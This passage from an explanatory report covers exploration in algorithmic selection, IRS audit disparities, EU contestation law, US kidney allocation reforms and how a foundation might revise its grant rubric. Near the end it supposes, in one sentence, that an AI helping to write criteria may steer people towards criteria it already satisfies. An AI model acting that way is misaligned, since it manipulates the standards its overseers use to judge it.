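- otherwise, pick the remaining case with the highest predicted value, f(x).

With ε = 0.05, the foundation would fill about 50 of its 1,000 reading places at random. If it drew all 50 from the other 9,000 applications, each would have about a one in 180 chance of being read, however low its score.

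Upper-confidence-bound selection is more targeted. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each score, so that cases the model knows little about move up the ranking. Henderson and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and calculated:

optimistic score = average of the trees' predictions + Z × variance of the trees' predictions

Z sets how much uncertainty adds to a score. Suppose three trees put one application's chance of success at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and another's at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The averages are 0.50 and 0.40, so an ordinary model ranks the first application higher. The variances are about 0.002 and 0.06. With Z = 2, the scores become 0.503 and 0.52, and the second application ranks higher. The method's weakness is that it detects uncertainty only when the trees disagree. If all the trees learned from the same skewed records,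 they may give similar wrong estimates, and the application gets no bonus.

Henderson and colleagues also designed a method that samples in proportion to risk. It takes some of the highest-scoring cases outright, groups the cases into bins by score, and fills the remaining places by picking a bin at random and then a case within it. The chance of picking bin h is

π_h = λ_h ÷ (λ₁ + … + λ_H)

where λ_h is the average of exp(α × predicted value) in that bin. If α is zero, every bin has the same chance. With two bins whose cases have predicted values of 0.2 and 0.8, the lower bin gets about 35% of the picks when α is 1 and about 5% when α is 5.

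Because the organisation knows each case's chance of selection, p, it can correct for uneven sampling by counting each result 1/p times. Suppose the foundation's readers look at 200 of the 1,000 best rejected applications and 100 of the other 8,000. They find ten worth funding in the first batch and one in the second. Each of the ten stands for five applications and the one stands for 80, so the estimated total is 130. Most of that estimate depends on a single application because the readers sampled a much smaller share of the lower-scoring group.

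In the tax data, always auditing the taxpayers with the highest predicted values raised plenty of revenue but badly biased the estimates of unpaid tax across the population. Even a little random exploration greatly reduced the bias. Henderson and colleagues still consider this inadequate for many public uses, because only sampling with known probabilities guarantees an unbiased estimate. The uncertainty bonus led to more audits of high earners without raising more money.

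### How long exploration is worth its cost

Suppose a lender gains 0.2 units on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 0.8 on each default, so it needs a repayment rate above 80% to profit. It thinks a new group of borrowers is equally likely to repay 95% or 60% of the time. The average, 77.5%, is too low, so a lender that considers only the next loan will refuse to lend to the group. Fifty trial loans would lose 1.25 units on average, but they would almost certainly reveal which rate is right. If it is 95%, the next 1,000 loans would earn 150 units on average.

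Wei shows that a lender who gives less weight to later rewards should be lenient with a group at first, become stricter as evidence accumulates, and stop lending to the group for good if the results are bad enough. If the lender cares only about the average reward over an endless future, the best policies never end lending completely. Wei's model assumes that the group's repayment rate stays the same. If the rate can change, the lender has a stronger reason to keep checking, because a group that was once a bad risk may have become a good one.

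### A hiring model that explores

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) gives the most detailed comparison of an exploring model with a standard one. It uses a large American company's records of applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's screeners read résumés and decided whom to interview, and the researchers built two models to make the same choice. The standard model picked the applicants most likely to receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. The exploring model made the same prediction but added an upper-confidence-bound bonus. Both models kept learning from the results.

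| Who picks the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but it still found far more people worth hiring than the screeners did. It favoured applicants unlike those the company already had data on. Many of these applicants were Black or Hispanic, though the researchers had not programmed the model to increase diversity. When they removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring model still picked more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the screeners had.

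The two models' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the models picked. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways. First, they looked at applicants the company had interviewed and found that those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired. The screeners' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired.

The figures in the table come from a second method, inverse propensity weighting, which uses interviewed applicants to stand in for similar people who were not interviewed. If the company interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain profile, each of those interviewees counts ten times. This works only if the screeners had no useful information that the researchers lacked. That is plausible here, because the screeners saw largely the same résumés as the researchers and never met the applicants. But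 the method cannot estimate results for a profile that the company never interviewed.

The third method used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If screeners could spot talent that didn't show up in the data, the applicants picked by strict screeners should have done better, but they didn't. The researchers also studied borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient screener. Among them, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

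This work used past records, so the models could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. A company that used the exploring model in practice would get results for everyone it picked, and might learn faster.

### Judging exploration by a different yardstick

Both hiring models counted an applicant as a success if the company hired them. The exploring model could therefore find people the company would hire but its screeners had overlooked, but its results could not show whether interviewers were looking for the wrong qualities. If the interviewers had preferred confident talkers to good analysts, the model would have found more confident talkers from a wider range of backgrounds.

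If people judge the results of exploration by the original criterion, they can correct predictions but can't learn whether the criterion itself is wrong. Suppose the foundation's rubric rewards projects that are likely to finish on time, and the foundation funds some low-scoring projects as an experiment. If it checks only whether they finished on time, it learns how well the rubric predicts punctuality. To learn whether punctuality deserves so much weight, it has to check something else, such as whether the projects changed how doctors treat the disease.

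Li and colleagues made a small check of this kind, using performance ratings and promotion records for a few of the people the company hired. Their models' scores seemed to match these records better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the screeners did. The result is only suggestive, because the check leaves out everyone the company turned down.

An organisation should record more about its exploratory cases than its current criteria require, because it may later need to test a criterion that nobody had thought of when the experiment began.

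### What random tax audits revealed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had data of this kind. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, and many check only one or two items, but it also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line for research. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of these random audits, together with records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the 2014 tax year.

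The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes that can exceed the tax they owe. According to *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the credit but received 43% of the audits of claimants.

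More cheating by Black claimants did not explain the disparity, because the IRS still audited them more when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. The researchers then used the random audits to simulate selecting returns with different aims. Black claimants had the higher audit rate when claimants were selected by how much they had overclaimed in credits, which is close to the agency's stated aim, but the lower rate when claimants were selected by total dollars underreported.

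What an agency looks for can change whom it audits first. In an invented example, one person claims a child who doesn't qualify and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income, receives $1,500 too much in credits and avoids $4,000 in other taxes. An agency that looks for overclaimed credits will audit the first person first, while one that looks for the largest total underpayment will start with the second. In the real data, the claimants who underreported most tended to have hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Claims for children who didn't meet the rules were more common on Black taxpayers' returns.

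The IRS could not have found this by doing more of its usual audits, because an audit that checks only whether a child qualifies will never uncover hidden business income. The agency's main measure of success had a similar problem. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the IRS tries to keep down the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. But if someone never answers its letters, the IRS closes the audit as a change. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Since the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it may keep choosing the kinds of people who don't reply, whether or not they owe anything.

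Prediction errors also appear to have contributed to the audit gap. Black claimants overclaimed credits more often, but the gap was larger than that difference would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data, such as data on child custody, may predict eligibility less well for Black families. Better data could fix that part of the gap without changing the aim of the audits.

The reversal does not prove that the agency had the wrong aim. SIEPR notes that some people in government think it worse to pay a benefit to someone who doesn't qualify than to miss other unpaid tax. Cost also matters, because an early version of the study put an audit of a claimant with business income at about $385, compared with $29 for other claimants. But Elzayn and colleagues found that selecting the same number of claimants by total dollars of unpaid tax would uncover more of it, despite the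 higher cost per audit. The random audits revealed the consequences of a technical setting, so people could debate it as a policy choice.

### How the tax agency responded

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) accepted the general findings and promised far fewer audits focused on certain credits. The agency also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and announced two pilots of new ways to choose returns to audit.

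The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) later reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. This spared many people an audit but did not by itself change which claimants the agency chose first. A new scoring model and one of the pilots were meant to predict errors better. The other pilot, which began in August 2024, came closest to testing a new criterion, because it looked at business expenses on claimants' returns and explored the finding about larger amounts of unpaid tax.

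The agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, so TIGTA warned that it would be unable to tell how much its efforts had helped. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. In September 2024, a subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity also said that it could not yet assess whether the changes would work. The broader pattern seems to have persisted. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

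### When AI chooses the research sample

The IRS stopped using its traditional method of choosing the research sample after the 2019 tax year and has begun using AI to choose it. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes two new samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns a year, AI models help sort returns into groups by how much the agency might learn from them. The agency then draws at random from each group, so every return has some chance of selection. For the second, of 2,500, the agency picks returns for which the models predict a large change in tax.

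This could make the research more efficient, especially for new kinds of tax evasion. But the second sample provides little information about returns that the models wrongly rate as harmless, because the agency doesn't choose those. Random audits exposed the problem among returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, but the new design includes fewer than 500 of these a year, down from more than 2,500. With a fifth as many returns, the margin of error for this group more than doubles.

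Officials hope to fill the gap by combining the research sample with ordinary audits. This would bring back the problem of selective labels unless they can correct for how the agency chose those audits. When GAO examined the new design in 2024, the IRS had no plan for evaluating it. The IRS has since written most of a plan, but GAO reports that work on a process for validating the models was on hold in May 2025. The research division has also lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

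An organisation can safely use AI to decide where to sample more heavily, as long as every case keeps a known chance of selection that isn't too small. It should also keep a modest sample that no model has influenced, to check the rest against.

### Reading a sample of the rejected pile

As a smaller first step, the foundation can read 300 of its 9,000 rejected applications, chosen at random. Each of the 20 readers would read 15, which would take about seven and a half hours at half an hour per application. The readers should not see the scores, and the foundation should mix in some applications from the top 1,000 so that readers don't assume every application is bad.

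Suppose they find none that deserved funding. The other 8,700 could still include some. If a share q of the pile deserved funding, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so the foundation can be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 90 good applications. The upper bound on q is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

If they find six, the best estimate is 2% of the pile, or 180 applications. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 65 to 390. Even 65 might be alarming if the foundation makes only 50 grants a year, because it may be rejecting more good applications unread than it funds.

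The readers may have picked some of the six by mistake. If they wrongly approve 2% of undeserving applications, they would pick about six from a pile with no deserving ones. The foundation should therefore give those six to other readers, mixed with recently funded applications and again without scores. It should also check whether each low score came from a misreading or from the rubric.

Lawyers often use a similar check, called an elusion test, when they search large collections of documents for evidence. Before they stop, they read a random sample of what the software discarded. In a study by Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, lawyers used keyword searches on about 40,000 documents in a lawsuit and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. By sampling documents that the searches had not retrieved,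 the researchers estimated that the true figure was about 20%.

Lawyers in an elusion test usually apply the same definition of relevance as before, so they find prediction errors. The foundation's readers can also find problems with the rubric if they start without it.

### Lotteries for research grants

To see real outcomes, the foundation has to fund some projects that it would otherwise reject. Some funders already use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, or only among those too close to separate. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed applicants for these grants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not.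 Only 40% supported it for other types of grant. Applicants who had won were more supportive, so the answers may reflect whether people had won as much as whether they thought a lottery was fair.

Funders mostly adopt lotteries to save reviewers' time or reduce bias, but a lottery is also an experiment. Winners and losers should be alike on average, so a funder can compare them later to see what difference the grant made. The funder can also check whether higher-scoring winners achieved more than lower-scoring ones. If they didn't, the scores were not much use for predicting achievement within that range.

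A funder learns nothing from an ordinary partial lottery about proposals that reviewers removed before the draw. To test its rubric, the foundation would have to include some low-scoring applications that readers had checked were safe and basically sound. Results would come slowly. If it gave five of its 50 grants a year to such projects, it would have 20 after four years, and many would still be running. If six of the 20 succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. A small funder will therefore learn more in the short run from reading rejected applications, or from pooling its lottery results with other funders.

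### The cost and ethics of randomising people's chances

A process gives up less by exploring if it replaces only the lowest-scoring cases it would have accepted. When the foundation gives 50 of its 1,000 reading places to random applications, the applications ranked 951 to 1,000 lose their places. They probably scored almost the same as the next 50, which nobody would have read anyway.

Still, the applicant ranked 960th can fairly complain about losing a place to someone with a much lower score. The best answer is that if the rubric is wrong about diseases without a registry, a fixed rule shuts out the same researchers every year. Awarding a share of places at random gives them some chance and might eventually expose the mistake. This justifies only as much randomness as the foundation needs to test the rubric, and only if someone analyses the results, because otherwise the applicant loses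 a place without the foundation learning anything from it.

Exploration is harder to justify when it burdens the people selected. A random tax audit often falls on someone who has done nothing wrong, and Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of low-income taxpayers during an audit. Chien and colleagues warn that even acceptance can hurt people, since someone who gets a loan at random may default and end up with worse credit, and random medical screening can lead to unnecessary tests. An organisation should therefore use the smallest sample that can answer its question and reduce the harm to those it picks. The IRS could, for example, pay refunds during research audits.

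Exploration sometimes puts other people at risk. A court that released defendants at random to test its risk scores could endanger the public, and a child-welfare office should never randomly ignore calls that seem urgent. The office could investigate a few extra calls with low scores, but these visits burden families too. Where deliberate random choices are unacceptable, researchers can often use variation that already exists. Courts and offices frequently assign cases to whichever judge or worker is available, and, as in the hiring study, some decision-makers are more lenient than others.

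Another option is to tell people what they could change to be accepted, which researchers call recourse. If the foundation told applicants that a credible plan to build a registry would raise their feasibility score, some would reapply with one, and the foundation could fund them and see how their projects turned out. In Chien and colleagues' simulations, recourse worked best when the suggested change also made success more likely. Otherwise people may change only what the model measures, for example by adding a paragraph about a registry they don't intend to build. When an organisation doesn't know which features cause success, Chien and colleagues recommend combining recourse with accepting some people at random.

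The foundation should announce the random share in the call for applications, including how many places it covers and who is eligible, so that applicants can decide whether a small chance is worth the work of applying. It should not tell its readers which applications were chosen at random, because they might judge those applications more harshly, and the experiment would then appear to confirm the scores it was meant to test.

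## Who may change the criteria, and how should a change be made?

Suppose the readers' notes, an audit and a sample of rejected applications all suggest that the foundation's feasibility criterion penalises diseases without a patient registry. Next year's applicants will lose points for the same reason unless the board, which has authority over the rubric, changes it. But the board may never vote on the finding if nobody has to put it on the agenda. Rejected applicants have the strongest motive to force a change, so it matters what the law lets them challenge.

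### What European law lets people challenge

The most relevant European laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act cover systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers, schools and lenders use.

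| Provision | What it secures | Does it reach the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person can usually ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision | No, only that person's decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | Only by stopping the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | It may reveal the criterion but gives no right to change it |

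Suppose the author of application A, which the foundation rejected unread, invokes Article 22. It's debatable whether losing a grant is serious enough for the article to apply, but the foundation agrees to a review. The reviewer checks the score of 3 for feasibility, finds that it follows from the rubric and rejects the application again. That could well satisfy the law, because the right to contest a decision doesn't include a right to have the rubric changed.

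Article 14 comes closest to giving someone power over the criterion, since an overseer who can stop the system could refuse to restart it until someone fixes the rubric. Few employees would do that just because they thought a weight was too high. An applicant could learn from an explanation under Article 86 that they lost the grant because of the missing registry, and would then at least have something specific to complain about.

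Discrimination law goes further, because a court can find that a criterion is itself unlawful. But it protects people only on particular grounds, such as race or age, so nobody can use it to challenge a rubric for being unfair to obscure diseases.

### Rights that have not started yet

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI systems inside products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which is not named in the postponement. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed,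 so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either. Research grants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so both articles probably would not apply to the foundation.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives owners of older systems a reason not to change them. A lender that suspects its system has been predicting the wrong thing might put off a redesign that would bring the system under those rules. Lawyers could argue about whether a new weight or proxy counts as a substantial modification.

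The amendment does make some audits easier. It allows organisations that use AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to the providers of high-risk systems. A lack of such data spoiled many of New York's bias audits. However, Orrick points out that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

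### Giving the people judged a say

A legal right to contest a decision usually applies after the decision has been made. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink and colleagues argue that designers should make AI systems responsive to human intervention throughout their life, including while people are still deciding what the systems are for. Their framework includes ways to request human review, tools that let outsiders examine the system, and development methods that bring disagreements into the open. Under this approach, people could object to the foundation's rubric before it is used to reject anyone.

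Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the AI system. Ji argues that a competent official isn't enough if the person being judged has no room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. Ji also objects that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the target. For example, if the foundation tells A's author to come back with a plan for a registry, the author learns how to meet the feasibility criterion but still can't dispute whether the criterion makes sense.

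Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns life choices such as careers, so it offers no evidence that participation improves criteria. Ji also cites critics who warn that consultation can merely lend legitimacy to a system if the same people keep authority over it. A foundation could, for example, meet with patients repeatedly and then carry out its original plan. The American system for allocating kidneys gives patients real votes, and its history shows fairly well what those votes can and can't achieve.

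### How the American kidney rules changed

In the United States, national software ranks the candidates for each kidney donated by someone who has died. The software is not advanced AI, but the published rules it follows are a scoring scheme in the sense used here. David Robinson, who studies how people govern algorithms, tells the history of these rules in *Voices in the Code*, a book from the Russell Sage Foundation, and in a talk for Data & Society. At the time of the talk, more than 100,000 people were waiting and the software coordinated about 15,000 transplants a year.

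The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, and transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on its board. The nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) has run the system, and a separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the results and simulates proposed changes. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson compares this separation to financial auditing, where the people who check the work should not be the people who do it.

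By the early 2000s, it was well known that the scheme often gave old patients young kidneys that would outlast them, and gave young patients old kidneys that wore out and left them needing another transplant. A federal rule of 2000 already required the network to balance efficient use of organs with fair access, and UNOS began leading a revision of the scheme in 2003.

The first serious proposal was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. In the Registry's simulation, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled, and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half. At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, a 54-year-old traffic engineer called Clive Grawe objected. Grawe had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and he had looked after his well enough to need a transplant only later in life. The proposal would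 have penalised him for that. The network eventually dropped the idea.

The second proposal would have given the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of candidates likely to live longest, and the rest to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), this proposal failed too, because the government argued that using age so explicitly broke the Age Discrimination Act.

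The third proposal kept the matching for the best kidneys but allocated the others mostly by waiting time. The old rules counted waiting time from when a patient joined the list, which favored people with good access to doctors. The proposal changed this so that the count could start when the patient began dialysis, a better proxy for how long someone had needed a kidney. After the new rules took effect on 4 December 2014, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed considerably.

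The simulation showed the trade-off between a young patient's extra years and an old patient's chance of a transplant, but people still had to decide how to weigh them. Those who had found "maximise life years" attractive in the abstract could see whom it would exclude. Robinson doesn't claim that everyone ended up agreeing. People argued long enough to accept a compromise they had helped to make, and some were just worn down.

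The change took so long that patients spent more than a decade under rules the network knew were wasteful. The new scheme may also have harmed some patients, since *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* raises the possibility that excess deaths fell disproportionately on middle-aged recipients.

### What a decade of debate missed

The network divided the country into zones and offered organs within the donor's zone first. A patient's zone affected their chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. Yet Robinson read thousands of pages from the ten-year debate and found hardly any discussion of the zones.

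The issue came up in November 2017, when Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because one from just across the river in New Jersey could go to a less sick patient there. Within days the courts had forced the network to replace the zones it used to allocate lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. Kidney allocation switched to circles in 2021, with a radius of 250 nautical miles. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that one large centre then received more offers and did more transplants, but that there were concerns about organs spending longer outside the body.

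The network spent ten years on the weight given to age and less than a week on a bigger change to the rules for lungs. The speed seems to have depended on who was pushing for the change, rather than on how much harm the old rule did. Courts are a useful last resort when a committee overlooks something, but a week leaves little time for simulation or public comment.

### Repairing decisions made under the old criterion

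The network later had to decide what it owed people already harmed by a bad formula. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, a common version adjusted Black patients' results, based on a few small studies and a false theory about creatinine. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of them qualified late for a transplant.

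In June 2022 the network's board voted to ban the adjustment, which corrected the criterion for new patients. But the ban gave people already on the list no way to recover the waiting time they had lost, as OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* explains. A second vote, in December, required hospitals to backdate those patients' waiting time.

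Under OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, every hospital with a kidney programme had to check its whole waiting list for affected Black candidates and apply for a correction for each of them by 3 January 2024. It also had to write to all its candidates before the check and again afterwards to say whether they were eligible. Patients therefore didn't have to discover the error themselves or prove that it had kept them from getting a kidney.

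The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. This compares one period with another, so something else may have contributed. Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Among the rest, some did not learn that they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed, and hospitals may not have been able to find old test results for others.

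*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 patients at one hospital who were eligible for a correction, 109 received it and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Another 26 had already had a transplant, and nine had died. The dispute continues, as a court in February 2026 allowed a Black veteran to proceed with a suit against UNOS over his kidney scores, according to Caulder (2026) in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*.

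### The parts of a change

The foundation needs a much lighter procedure than this, but it should borrow several parts. First, the rubric needs a named owner, who can be the person already responsible for answering readers' notes. The owner also receives the audit findings and must answer each note or finding within a fixed time, say two months, by proposing a change or explaining why not. The board votes on the proposals, because if the owner could also approve them, one person's taste would decide who got funded.

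Every version of the scoring scheme should have a number, and every decision should be stored with the number of the version that produced it. The record of each version should include the wording, weights, threshold and exact language model, because a new model can score the same application differently under the same wording. It should also include who proposed each change, who voted for it and why. Without these details, the foundation couldn't later identify which applicants a faulty version had affected.

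Before using a new version to make decisions, the foundation should run it alongside the old one, as "la Caixa" did with its models. Both versions would score the same 10,000 applications, but only the old version's scores would determine which ones are read. Suppose the two versions would give 80 of the 1,000 reading places to different applications. Readers could then compare 40 pairs, each made up of one application that only the old version would admit and one that only the new version would. They wouldn't be told which version chose which application. If they preferred the new version's choice in 27 pairs, the result would be some evidence for the change, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if they had no real preference. If they divided evenly, the change might not be worth the disruption.

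The trial should also report which applicants do worse under the new rubric. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a scheme under which some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are, and trace such effects to technical decisions that looked minor. A breakdown by age before launch might have revealed this. However, a trial on old applications cannot show how people will respond to the new rubric. Once applicants learn that it rewards a plan for collecting data, nearly all of them will include one.

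Trials take time as well. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports that simulation had become a bottleneck in revising the kidney rules, and it introduces a faster method. The foundation's trial should take only about a day, since it just has to score each application twice.

A change should also be reversible. The old version therefore has to remain usable, which may be difficult if a supplier withdraws the model behind it. The board should set a date for checking the results and decide in advance what would make it reverse the change. The transplant network published such a check two years after it banned the race adjustment, and OPTN (2024) found that the results largely matched the policy's intentions.

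That leaves the applicants whom the old version rejected. Suppose the foundation rescores last year's applications and finds 80 that would have reached its readers under the new rubric. It makes 50 grants for every 1,000 applications its readers see, so if these 80 are about as good as the rest, roughly four of them would have won one. The foundation can't tell which four without reading all 80. It could write to all 80 applicants and guarantee that a person will read their application in the next call, which would give each reader four more applications, or about two hours' more work. Nobody who won a grant under the old rubric should lose it.

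### The case for leaving criteria alone

All this makes change safer, but there is a strong argument for changing criteria rarely. If the foundation cuts the weight on feasibility this year, two equally good teams with identical proposals can get opposite decisions because one applied a year earlier. Changes also make it harder to plan. People can plan around a mediocre rule if they know it will last, but a laboratory that spent two years building a registry because the rubric rewarded it may find that those points now go to something else.

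The argument is strongest when people have given something up because they relied on a rule. Americans who donate a kidney while alive get priority if they later need one themselves, and they can't undo the donation if that rule changes. In 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) was planning a new scheme that would combine all the factors used to rank patients into one weighted score. Donors and recipients who commented on OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* feared that past donation would become one factor among many. One recipient said they would never have let a sister-in-law donate without the guarantee. Christie Thomas, a kidney specialist who had spent 30 years meeting possible donors, compared the guarantee to a promissory note.

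A board that revises its criteria often can also end up reacting to chance variation, and could easily do worse than one that ignores the results. Suppose the success rate for projects on diseases without a registry stays at 30%, and the foundation gets results from 20 of them each year. If it drops this type of project whenever fewer than a quarter succeed in a year, it will do so by mistake about one year in four. If it instead pools five years of results before deciding, the chance of a mistake falls to about one in nine, and it makes the decision only once every five years.

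A fixed rubric also keeps insiders from adjusting the weights to favour a friend's project. A small cut in the weight on feasibility was enough to put application C above application D. Anyone who has seen the applications can look for a change that helps their friend, and can easily find a respectable reason for it.

But it does so only if people follow it. American transplant organisations sometimes skip the published order when they place a kidney. ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* reports that this happened in 4,595 transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of those from deceased donors. The practice had grown at least tenfold since 2020. The researchers found that organisations were skipping the order earlier and with less justification than the official rationale supports. Strict rules that are slow to change may encourage this, because staff who can't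 revise a rule have a reason to work around it.

### Stable between revision dates

Most of these objections are to changes at unpredictable times, and fixed revision dates largely answer them. The foundation could revise its rubric once a year, publish the new version six months before the call opens, and make no further changes until it has chosen the winners. Everyone competing for the same money would then face the same rubric. Applicants in different years might still face different rubrics, but they are not competing with each other.

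Fixed dates also make favouritism harder, because the board must choose the weights before it sees any applications. A member could still tilt the rubric towards a whole field. Published reasons and a record of the votes would help outsiders spot this. Members who plan to apply, or whose colleagues do, should not vote. To guard against noise, the board can require more evidence for a large change than for a small one, and pool several years of results before it drops a type of project.

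When people have relied on a promise, the organisation can usually keep it for them and change the rule for everyone else. For kidney donors, this would require few exceptions. Thomas estimated that only about 0.2% of more than 150,000 living donors, or around 300 people, would ever need a transplant and be healthy enough to join the list. Future donors would know the new terms before deciding whether to donate, though fewer might come forward.

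Some faults are too serious to leave until the next scheduled date, so an organisation needs an emergency route that is harder to use than the ordinary one and closes automatically. OPTN (2026) records that the transplant network's board changed the scoring of lung candidates by emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. In a letter about changes to the lung score, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that they had seen no start date, so candidates could not tell how their place on the list might change. They were also worried about how the network had treated the unanimous recommendations of its expert committee. An emergency change should at least have a start date, a written reason, and an end date after which the old rule returns unless the board confirms the new one.

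How often the criteria should be revised depends on what people lose when they change. Applicants to the foundation start afresh with every call, so an annual revision does them little harm. People on a transplant list build up priority over years, and each change can take some of it away, so the network has good reason to revise more slowly and to compensate those who lose out. But the race adjustment lasted more than 20 years, and for most of that time its stability did not benefit the patients it kept off the list.

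## Can AI help people revise the criteria it applies?

A board that has decided to change its rubric still has to think of a better one. AI can help by suggesting criteria, inventing difficult cases or showing what a new rule would mean in practice. But a model that helps write the criteria may steer people towards ones it already satisfies. A bad criterion can do more harm when companies use it to train AI models, because it then shapes the model itself.

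### Provoking second thoughts about a rubric

Castañeda and colleagues designed InDecision for people who recognise what they want only when they see it. The user describes a decision and what a good option would look like. A language model then generates eight options, including edge cases meant to test the stated criteria, and the user has to cut them to three. The tool uses these choices to infer up to six criteria, which the user can rank, delete or add to.

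The user also chooses between narrower meanings for each criterion. In graduate admissions, for example, "research acumen" could mean published work, skill at communicating research or good experimental design. The tool then generates eight more options that fit or challenge the revised criteria, and the process repeats until the user is confident in the criteria.

The foundation's board could use such a tool before it writes a new rubric. One of the invented applications might propose an excellent trial that a drug company would probably pay for anyway. If board members kept rejecting it despite its high scores, the tool could suggest adding a criterion for whether a trial needs the foundation's money.

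In a pilot, 11 people used InDecision to think about an important decision in their own lives. Some had seen their decision as a choice between two options and were surprised by realistic options in between. But people often thought of new criteria while looking at the options, and had forgotten most of them by the time the tool let them edit the criteria. Some also found a ranked list too limiting, because they cared about how the criteria depended on one another. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that anyone had better criteria at the end than they would have written alone.

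### Deriving criteria from real cases

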